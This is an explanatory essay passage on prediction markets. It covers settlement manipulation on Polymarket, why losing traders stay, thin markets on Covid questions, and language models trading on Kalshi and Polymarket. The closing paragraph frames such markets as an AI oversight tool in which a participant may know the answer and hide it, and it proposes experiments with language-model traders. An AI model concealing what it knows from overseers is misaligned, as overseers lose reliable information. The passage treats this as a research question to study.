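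Other traders may change the fact that settles the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines five-minute Polymarket contracts that pay according to whether a price rises or falls. It classes 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators because each took part in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. This definition doesn't require an account to have moved the price itself, so some of the 821 may only have profited from manipulation by others.

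### Why losing traders keep trading

An exchange can keep growing while most losers leave, as long as new traders arrive. Polymarket's enormous growth, even though most of its users lose, therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that less informed traders will leave. The figures on profits and losses don't show how many losers quit. Almost half of the two million accounts active since early 2025 had gained or lost less than 10 dollars, which The Edge Singapore takes as a sign of people trying it out. Some Kalshi traders placed only one bet in a month, on an election.

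Not all of them leave after a small loss. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* suggests that many people bet much more than a trial amount. According to FlowingData, Polymarket's users lose at about the same rate as people who bet on sports online, and sports betting has always had customers despite their losses.

People have several reasons to keep making bets that lose on average:

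- They enjoy it. Asterisk (2026) found that about 90 percent of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sports.
- They want to back their side, as Kalshi's one-time traders seem to have done with Harris.
- They overrate their chances. Charles Martineau, one of Akey's co-authors, says that the findings took his own students aback.
- They may be insuring themselves, as when a company bets on a tariff that would hurt it.

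An AI system that trains on its winnings has none of these reasons, so it will learn to stop.

Without such traders, the skilled ones would have nobody to win from. If only the busiest traders on Kalshi had remained, their average return would have been zero at best. Finance Magnates notes that automated traders do better as more ordinary people join. An operator whose market contains only AI systems should expect them to do worse, and should subsidize the market from the start.

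Even human traders don't stay for questions that don't interest them. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. According to Asterisk, these attracted an average of only $8,000 each and made several large errors. One market gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant pushed them over it. Asterisk also compared thousands of markets on useful questions and found that those with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no clear relation for shorter ones. So heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a question like whether a program has a security hole is unlikely to attract much trading anyway.

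### Language models as traders

AI systems already trade in these markets. FutureSearch, a company run by the Asterisk article's author, entered language models in a play-money market in January 2024, and they did better than most of the human participants. Real money has been harder to win. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six leading language models traded for 57 days. On Kalshi, every model lost between 16 and 30.8 percent of its starting money. On Polymarket, the average loss was 1.1 percent.

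Such losses don't show that the models forecast badly, because a trader's profit also depends on timing and bet size, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out. The large difference between the two exchanges suggests that these factors mattered a lot. Newer models may also do better. Still, the losses show that an honest AI system can lose money when it trades among better-informed or faster traders.

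It can also take a long time to find out whether an AI trader improves on the market's forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measure this by how much smaller a model's squared error is than the market's, so a model that copies the price scores zero. They calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 settled questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. If one team of experts took a week to settle each question, 350 questions would take nearly seven years.

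Zhang and colleagues' models bet on public events and had access to much the same news. Oversight is more like Deck and colleagues' laboratory market, where every trader holds a different clue and one participant may know the answer and want to hide it. Language models could replace the people in that market at little cost, and the experimenters would know exactly what price the clues justified. They could also vary what Deck and colleagues held fixed, such as the manipulator's share of the money and whether honest traders can buy a second clue.
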